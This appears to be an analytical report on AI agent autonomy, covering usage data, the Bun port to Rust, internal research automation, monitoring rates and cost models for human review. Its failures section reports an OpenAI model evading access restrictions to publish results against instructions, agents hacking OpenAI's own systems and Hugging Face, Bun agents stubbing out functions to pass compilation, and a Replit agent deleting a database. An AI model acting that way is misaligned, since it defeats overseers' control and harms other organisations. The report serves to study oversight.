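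After January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* adds that the length of these turns recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The rise up to January had been gradual, without a jump at each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' trust and ambitions were growing and that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

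Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports similar figures for other companies that use Claude Code. Jellyfish sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The median run lasted one minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94. Jellyfish's method counts idle time and cannot give a value below one minute. It also can't distinguish runs that a person started from runs that a program started, which may be one reason Jellyfish's longest runs are longer than Anthropic's.

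Long runs make up a small share of all runs but a larger share of running time. The longest 5% of runs take more time in total than the shortest half (our calculation from Jellyfish's percentiles). However, agents spend much of this time waiting. One ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another only checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

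Two of Jellyfish's conclusions need caution. It says new models such as Claude Opus 4.7 are extending long runs, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length was already between 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. It rose above 150 minutes when people first tried Opus 4.7, then settled near 90. Jellyfish also calls long runs more productive because the longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits as turns below the 90th percentile. But by its own percentiles, the longest turns also lasted at least 23 times as long on average, so they produced no more commits per hour (own arithmetic).

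### How much do users hand over?

More experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves every command has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

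The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Princeton's research found that agents are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which is a reason to take that caveat seriously.

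Jellyfish found that in 83% of the longest turns, people were active for no more than 30% of the time. The same was true of only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Part of the difference comes from measuring activity as a share of the turn, since one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. Anthropic found a similar pattern among its customers' agents when it compared tasks by complexity instead of running time. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they didn't.

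Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model was used to identify the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when it controlled planning as well as execution.

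Across all sessions, a prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. If each action counts as a step, the average Claude Code turn is about ten steps long, and two thirds of deployed agents in the MAP survey take at most ten steps. A typical session has about four turns, so roughly one session in 250 would include a turn in the top 0.1% (own arithmetic).

Both Anthropic studies cover only interactive use of Claude Code, though the company says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Runs started by a script or schedule are the least likely to have anyone watching, so the studies probably miss much of the unsupervised work.

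### The port of Bun

The best-documented long agent run of 2026 is the port of Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, at a cost of around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

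This is a company's account of its own product. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released. The developer Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed one part of the account. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, and Willison found signs of an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

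Sumner did the port in stages. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran about 50 workflows, most of which used the same loop. One agent wrote a piece of code, two others checked it for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth corrected it. Once the files were written, the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read their output and changed the loop when something went wrong. Willison calls the result an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

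In terms of the earlier checkpoint calculation, the port was a very long job made of short segments. The compiler and tests made checking easy enough to do after almost every piece of work. Each task also ran inside a fixed loop, which makes the port closer to a structured workflow than to the work of an open-ended agent.

Few projects could copy these conditions. The agents had a working program to imitate, so nobody had to decide what the new one should do. Bun also had more than 60,000 tests, written in a language that let Sumner run them on both the old and new versions. A clinic, for example, has no correct version of next week's insurance requests to compare an agent's work against, and no similar set of tests.

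Even these tests missed some errors. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), and Sumner says the team has fixed all of them. In one, a placeholder value left in the new code cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded that limit.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies also let agents do a growing share of their own research. In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, "leads" means that the agent can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work reached the next level, where no person is involved. The 26% therefore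 shows how much initiative the agents have, but doesn't measure unattended work or how long they run.

Anthropic runs too many agents for people to supervise each one closely. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system checks for problems afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 are sent to people. The low blocking rate is only mildly reassuring, because it doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor let through.

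By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or about 25 hours of running time, often from several agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or a rescue, so this figure doesn't measure how much help the agents needed.

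From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff were also gaining experience during those months, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

Both companies reported all these figures themselves, and both sell the agents they describe. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also used its own metrics to judge that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. OpenAI's admission that people often had to intervene is more credible than most such claims, because it makes the company's product look less capable.

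### Why are these cases mostly in software?

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample of its customers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting tool calls can overstate software's share of agent use, because coding agents make many calls as they repeatedly edit and rerun the same files. If a coding job took 40 calls and an insurance request took ten, software would account for 80% of the calls even with equal numbers of each. The Decoder's headline that agents "barely exist anywhere else" therefore goes too far.

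Even so, long runs suit software better than most other work. A compiler or a test can expose many errors within seconds, while the agent can still fix them. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort and the same expertise as producing it.

Mistakes in software are also easier to undo. Developers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can discard a faulty change before it reaches users. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the sample was mostly low-risk work. The clinic can't take back the insurance agent's most important action, which is submitting the request.

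Expert users also help, though probably less. In the study of 400,000 sessions, a prompt from a novice led to about five actions and a prompt from an expert to about 12. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code, so the remaining sessions were not all failures. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

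Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not a job in software. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other occupations. A nurse who knows what an insurer requires may therefore direct an agent well, but she would still have no quick way to test the result. Outside software, the lack of quick tests probably keeps runs short more than any shortage of skilled users does.

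### Are there long unattended runs outside software?

Few examples have been published, and most are series of short tasks. In Anthropic's sample, the groups of actions that scored highest for autonomy included trading cryptocurrency for profit, sending meeting reminders and watching an inbox for urgent messages. A model assigned the scores, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. An agent that watches an inbox may run for weeks, but at each check it only looks for new messages and decides whether to alert somebody. An error in one check need not affect the next, so errors do not compound as they would in a single long task.

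Independent tests of agents on longer, messier tasks have had mixed results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes two studies by CRUX, a project based at Princeton. In the first, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Development took 45 minutes and accounted for only $25 of that. In the second, agents worked on open-ended research questions, and the researchers who had posed the questions rejected the results. Unlike the app agent, which had to produce an app that ran and passed Apple's process, the research agents had no comparable test by which to discover that their approach was wrong.

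Two studies are too few to establish how well agents handle such work, but they fit the pattern in the MAP interviews, where the one agent that explored freely was also a coding agent with tests. In the examples from late 2026, banks and utilities still had people make the final decisions.

### What has gone wrong?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks, after failures that its pre-deployment tests had not revealed. IT Brief New Zealand describes one of them. OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the model found an improvement. It had been told to report the result only in Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the challenge's public instructions, which called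 for a submission on GitHub. It worked for about an hour to get around restrictions on outside access, then posted the material publicly. Earlier models had failed at this part of the task and given up.

OpenAI discovered a more serious failure the same month. Its agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure and hacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (also mentioned in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI shut down the service it used to train models, then restored it with many more restrictions. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists the changes, including stronger isolation, no internet access for the models, fewer privileges and closer monitoring of long sessions.

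The agents in the Bun port caused smaller problems. About two minutes into the main run, agents sharing one copy of the code ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's work. Later, when told to make every part of the program compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Some of Bun's tests are designed to exhaust a computer's resources. Sumner thought instructions alone would not contain them, so he capped their memory and processor time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

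| Failure | Known cost | Limits added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model posted an internal result publicly | Unauthorised publication; staff lost access to the model for a time | New tests, monitoring of whole runs, more visibility and control for users, limited access |
| OpenAI's agents broke into systems, including Hugging Face's | Security breaches; a temporary shutdown of the training service; a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Isolation, no internet access, fewer privileges, closer monitoring |
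| Bun agents discarded one another's work | A short delay | A ban on the commands responsible; four separate copies of the code |
| Bun agents replaced faulty functions with stand-ins | A few hours | A rule that reviewers reject any workaround needing a long justification |
| Bun's tests exhausted the machine | Several crashes, even with the caps in place | Caps on memory and processor use |

The two OpenAI cases involved experimental models inside an AI company, so they are poor evidence of how often ordinary deployed agents behave this way. They are better evidence that instructions and a single barrier may not stop a capable agent that keeps trying. The Bun failures did little harm mainly because Sumner was watching and the agents were working on unreleased code.

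### Mistakes and unauthorised actions

The remedy for a failure depends on whether the agent did its task badly or did something outside the task. The placeholder in Bun's code was a mistake within the task, since Sumner wanted a faithful translation and the agents got one value wrong. A more accurate model would make fewer such mistakes, and a better test would catch more of them.

The model that posted to GitHub did its technical work well and then published the result against its instructions. More skill at the task would not have prevented this, and the model's greater persistence made it possible. Misunderstanding which of two conflicting instructions applied might explain why the model tried to post the result, but not why it spent an hour working to get past the restrictions that blocked it.

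The stand-ins in the Bun port are harder to classify. Empty functions compile, so the agents followed the literal instruction but defeated its purpose. Nobody had forbidden stand-ins, and a clearer rule stopped them within hours, so this was closer to a mistake than to a breach of authority.

A test that checks only the finished result would pass the GitHub run, as it would the airline agent that skipped the identity check. Suppose the clinic's agent writes a perfect request but also emails the patient's records to an outside specialist for advice. The nurse who reads the draft will find nothing wrong with it. To prevent the leak, the clinic has to block outside email or monitor what the agent does, however good its drafts become.

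Such limits need retesting when the model changes, since the restrictions that had stopped OpenAI's earlier models did not stop this one. OpenAI also observes that long runs create more opportunities for unwanted actions. Anthropic's monitor blocks only one decision in 47,000, but if the blocks were spread evenly, an agent would have about a 19% chance of at least one block in a run of 10,000 decisions, compared with about 0.02% in a run of ten (own arithmetic).

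## How much autonomy can a given task bear?

A team can let an agent work without review when the errors a reviewer would catch cost less than the review itself. Let e be the probability that the agent makes an error, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L the cost of an uncaught error and c the cost of one review. Each review prevents an average loss of e × d × L, so it pays when

e × d × L > c.

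The rule and its numbers are an illustration, not a published result. If an agent makes errors on 5% of tasks, review catches 70% of those errors, and each review costs $5, then review is worthwhile when an error costs more than about $143. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.5%, that threshold rises to about $1,430.

Suppose a shop's agent issues $40 refunds, and each wrong refund costs the shop $40. Reviewing a refund costs $5 and saves an average of $1.40 at the higher error rate, so the shop should let the agent issue refunds without review. If the agent also pays suppliers, and a $20,000 payment to the wrong account can't be recovered, reviewing a payment saves an average of $700 at the higher error rate and $70 at the lower one.

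The rule compares using the agent with and without review, but the shop could also give the work to an employee. The table adds this option, with an employee whose time costs $30 per case and who makes an error in 0.5% of cases.

| Average cost per case, including errors | Agent alone | Agent with review | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund, e = 5% | $2.00 | $5.60 | $30.20 |
| $40 refund, e = 0.5% | $0.20 | $5.06 | $30.20 |
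| $20,000 payment, e = 5% | $1,000 | $305 | $130 |
| $20,000 payment, e = 0.5% | $100 | $35 | $130 |

At the higher error rate, the employee should make the large payments, because a reviewer would miss 30% of the agent's errors, leaving an average loss of $300. If the error rate falls to a tenth of that, the shop should let the agent make the payments but keep the review. Dropping the review would make sense only if the agent erred less than about once in 2,800 payments.

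A careless reviewer also raises the error cost above which review pays for itself. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, review at the 5% error rate pays only when an error costs more than $735. For a $500 error, this review costs more than it saves, but that doesn't make the agent safe to leave alone. The shop needs a better check or a tighter limit on what the agent can do.

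### What the rule leaves out

An average error cost can obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If the refund agent had a one-in-100,000 chance per case of causing a $1 million loss, this would add $10 to the average cost of a refund, five times as much as its ordinary errors add at the 5% rate. The shop could hardly test for such a risk, since it would need about 300,000 runs without a disaster to show that the rate was lower (own arithmetic). A spending cap in the payment software would protect the shop more cheaply than reviewing every refund. American aviation regulators set a separate target for catastrophic errors, one per billion flight hours, instead of averaging them with minor faults.

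The rule also treats each case separately, but the same error can recur thousands of times. If the shop changes its returns policy and the agent then overpays every refund of one kind by $40, the shop loses $80,000 over 2,000 such refunds. No single refund justifies a $5 review, but once a reviewer catches one error, the shop can prevent the rest. Checking a random 2% of refunds costs an average of ten cents per refund. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, the shop will find the problem after about 71 faulty refunds on average, at a loss of roughly $2,900 (own arithmetic).

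Legal liability can make an error cost far more than the sum in dispute. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline may face a legal claim if its agent grants one customer a refund and refuses one to another in the same circumstances. They also cite a Canadian tribunal's decision that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell customers. The rule does not apply where a law or contract requires a person's approval.

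### Four features that set the limit

A team can rarely put exact numbers into the rule, but it can usually judge four features of a task. The first two are how much effort it takes to check the result and how much damage an error would do. Easy checks favour autonomy because an automatic test that takes almost no effort to run lets a team check everything and still leave the agent alone for hours.

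An error does less harm if the team can undo it. Sending meeting reminders is one of the more autonomous uses of agents in Anthropic's data. The agent can't take a reminder back, but a wrong one does little harm. A team therefore has reason to review an irreversible action only if an error would do serious harm.

The fourth feature is how long errors stay hidden. If a clinic sends 50 requests a week and the insurer takes six weeks to answer, 300 requests will go out before the first refusal reveals a repeated mistake. The delay also keeps the clinic from learning its agent's error rate, so it can't tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

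| Deployment | How the team checks the result | Can it undo an error? | When do errors appear? | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating Spark programs | Automatic tests | Yes, the agent works in an isolated copy | Quickly | Free exploration inside the copy |
| Port of Bun | Compiler, tests and other agents | Yes, until release | Mostly quickly | 11 days under one engineer |
| Diagnosing failures in online services | An engineer judges the diagnosis | The agent changes nothing | When the engineer tries the fix | Investigates alone, never acts |
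| Blocking a bank card (planned at DBS) | The customer sees the result | Usually | Quickly | Acts on the customer's instruction |
| Drafting credit memos at DBS | Bankers question the draft | Not easily, once the bank has lent the money | Possibly years later | Drafts only |
| Insurance approval | Experts read doubtful cases and a sample of the rest | No, once the request is with the insurer | After a delay or a financial loss | Fixed sequence of tasks |

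The deployments mostly fit the four features. The agents with fast tests and reversible work run longest, and people make the decisions where an error would be serious and slow to appear. This is only a rough test, since several of these cases suggested the features. The insurance agent fits least well. Its errors are hidden and hard to reverse, yet the experts apparently read only some of the output that the model judge scores highly. The clinicians who use the agent may check the rest, or the team may have decided that reading everything costs too much.

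A team has to apply the features to everything an agent can do, not only to its assigned task. OpenAI could easily check whether its model had made the NanoGPT training run faster, but the harm came from a public post unrelated to the run's speed. Setting autonomy for each action is therefore more useful than setting it for a whole agent. The clinic could let its agent search records without approval and still require a nurse to submit the form.

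### Where to put the checks in a long workflow

Economists have begun to model how many steps a company should let AI carry out between human checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or check the result after AI does it. The company can also let AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have the worker check only the last step's output.

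The worker prompts the AI, checks the final output and starts again if it is wrong. If one attempt takes t units of the worker's time and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, the expected total is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

The researchers give an example with three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
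| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the first two are cheaper by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 units. Having AI do all three in a chain costs 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units, even though AI fails the middle step 70% of the time. The chain costs so much less because the worker no longer has to do or check the expensive first step. If a person did the middle step, the chain would be broken and that saving would be lost.

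This result depends heavily on perfect checking. The chain succeeds in only about 26% of attempts, so the worker has to reject nearly three bad outputs for each good one. If the worker caught only 70% of bad outputs, about 47% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. If the worker did the first two steps by hand and AI did only the third, about 3% would be wrong at the same catch rate (own arithmetic). The model also assumes that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step, that failures are independent, and that a failed attempt has no consequences beyond the worker's lost time. An agent that always misreads a particular insurer's criteria would violate the independence assumption, because it would fail on every retry.

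Subject to those cautions, the model shows that the order of the steps also affects how much autonomy is worthwhile. The earlier checkpoint calculation left this out because it treated all steps as equally hard. In another of the researchers' examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the company does best to use no AI. If the two good steps are next to each other, it should chain them, which reduces the total time from 28 units to about 24 (calculated here from the researchers' figures). A clinic could therefore get more from the same agent by moving the tasks that need a nurse to the end of the workflow, if the work can be done in that order.

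The model also predicts sudden changes in how a company uses AI. In a two-step example, AI quality rises from 0 to 1. The success rate is equal to the quality on the easy step and to the quality raised to the 11th power on the hard step. Below a quality of 0.5, the company uses no AI. From 0.5 to about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easy step, and above 0.92 it chains both steps. Improvements within the middle range save some time but don't change how the work is arranged. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) makes the same argument and predicts that small improvements will have the least effect early in adoption, when quality is low. So if companies leave their checkpoints unchanged for a long time, that is poor evidence that they always will.

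To test the model, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined records of the occupational tasks people use Claude for with task sequences, some from business processes documented by practitioners and others generated by a language model. People used AI for consecutive steps more often than expected by chance. Similar steps were also more likely to be done with AI when the neighbouring steps were. This supports the idea that a step's position in a workflow matters. However, the data don't show where people checked the AI's work, so they can't confirm that people group AI steps together to reduce checking.

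In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model how automating some tasks affects the work that people keep. Their "O-ring" model is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In it, the qualities of all tasks multiply, so one badly done task can spoil the whole product. When a machine takes over some tasks, a worker has more time to do the rest well, which can raise the worker's income. By this logic, a nurse who no longer looks up policies could judge medical necessity more carefully, but only if the clinic doesn't fill the saved time with more requests. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

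### Why a long time horizon does not predict unattended use

METR's 50% time horizon doesn't measure the cost of failure or the ease of checking. If an agent fails half the time, a $5 review that catches 70% of errors is worth paying for whenever an error costs more than about $14. If an error costs $1,000, skipping that review makes sense only when the error rate is below about 0.7%. The time horizon at that reliability, over 99%, is far shorter, and nobody has measured it directly.

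A 50% success rate is enough when an automatic test catches every failure, retries are independent and failed attempts do no harm. The agent then needs two attempts on average, and nobody has to watch it. Two teams using the same model on tasks of the same length can therefore reasonably give it very different amounts of autonomy.

Anthropic nevertheless sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites the steady growth in long Claude Code turns, the falling number of interventions by its own staff, and a gap between METR's results and everyday use. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

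Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. One is the time a person would need, and the other is how long the agent ran. METR's agents also work in an idealised setting, with no people to consult and no real consequences, while Claude Code stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. The result also depends on the choice of a 50% success rate. At 80%, METR's first estimate for the same model was only 27 minutes, which would suggest no overhang, although that comparison would be just as invalid.

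Short turns may also mean that users had short tasks. Someone who asks an agent to fix a spelling error isn't withholding autonomy just because the agent finishes in 45 seconds. And the fall in interventions occurred among Anthropic's own staff, who know the product unusually well. A company could measure an overhang by randomly assigning similar tasks to closely and loosely supervised agents, then comparing the errors and the time people spent. Anthropic presents no evidence from such an experiment.

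Its data on customers' agents partly support the idea. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so people seem to be involved in many reversible ones. Some of those people may only be giving instructions, though, and even a reversible error can do a lot of damage if nobody notices it for months.

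The overhang is most plausible in software, where checking is easiest, and Anthropic acknowledges that trust may develop more slowly in other fields. Anthropic also argues from its findings that regulations should not require a person to approve every action, because experienced users tend to watch the agent and step in when necessary. The low catch rate for permission prompts supports this argument. But stepping in after a payment has gone out is too late, so the argument is much weaker against requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible actions.

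### Will the limits last?

Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may "endure as a deliberate design principle", and they recommend more research on agents that work under human supervision. They argue mainly that teams use people to evaluate the output and to supply knowledge of the field, neither of which better models automatically provide. Even agents that serve outside customers usually assist an expert who verifies the result.

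The weakness of this argument is that the need for human evaluation may be temporary. If a clinic had a dependable test for insurance requests, it would have one less reason to keep the nurse. Human involvement is more likely to last where someone must take legal responsibility, or where no test can determine whether the work is good. For small refunds, human involvement may already cost more than it saves.

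Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents that have more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person can correct its output, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated pilot into production, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft.

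This is sensible for tasks with similar stakes, but autonomy alone doesn't determine how reliable an agent must be. By the decision rule, the shop could leave its $40 refunds to an agent that gets up to 18% of them wrong, while a $20,000 payment requires an agent with an error rate below 0.036%. The recommendation also depends on the person catching the agent's errors. If reviewers miss most errors, an agent that assists people needs to be nearly as reliable as one that works alone.

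*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes slow change its central prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limits: improving AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors have serious consequences, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

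One of their examples shows how testing can miss errors. The healthcare software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The model based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. This made the predictions look accurate on old records, but a hospital needs the warning before the doctor has acted.

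The essay also argues that developers need experience from real use to make products reliable, and that safety limits how fast they can gather it. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, while developing self-driving cars took more than two decades. *Lab vs. Life* identifies the need for real-world experience as an assumption behind the forecast. The forecast would fail in any field where developers can train and test agents well enough in simulation, or where general improvements in models carry over without much local experience, and programming comes close to being such a field.

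Adoption in programming has been fast. The share of projects on GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. This weakens the general claim that organisations change slowly, but it weakens the claim about high-stakes work much less. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that reliability lags behind capability and that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact.

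Kapoor and Narayanan have since acknowledged that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In their newsletter in May 2026, they and their co-writers counted a Google project as further evidence of this. Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The co-writers criticised that claim because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and Google had not defined what counted as human intervention or released the code or logs.

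Others expect better models to remove most of the limits soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of rapid and widespread losses of office jobs, a forecast that Kapoor and Narayanan reject. The case for rapid change is that time horizons have been doubling every few months and that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. The thresholds in the chain model also support this case, because they mean companies could abruptly lengthen their agents' runs after years of little change.

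Better models make fewer errors, but they don't change who is liable for a payment or how long an insurer takes to answer. Even if an agent were good enough to make the $20,000 payments alone, the shop would need about 8,400 payments in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.036% (own arithmetic). Better models can also help with checking, for instance by writing tests or comparing a draft with the insurer's records, which could allow more autonomy in fields that now lack fast tests. Limits on autonomy are therefore likely to disappear first for low-stakes, reversible work with quick feedback, and to last longest for actions like the clinic's submission to the insurer.
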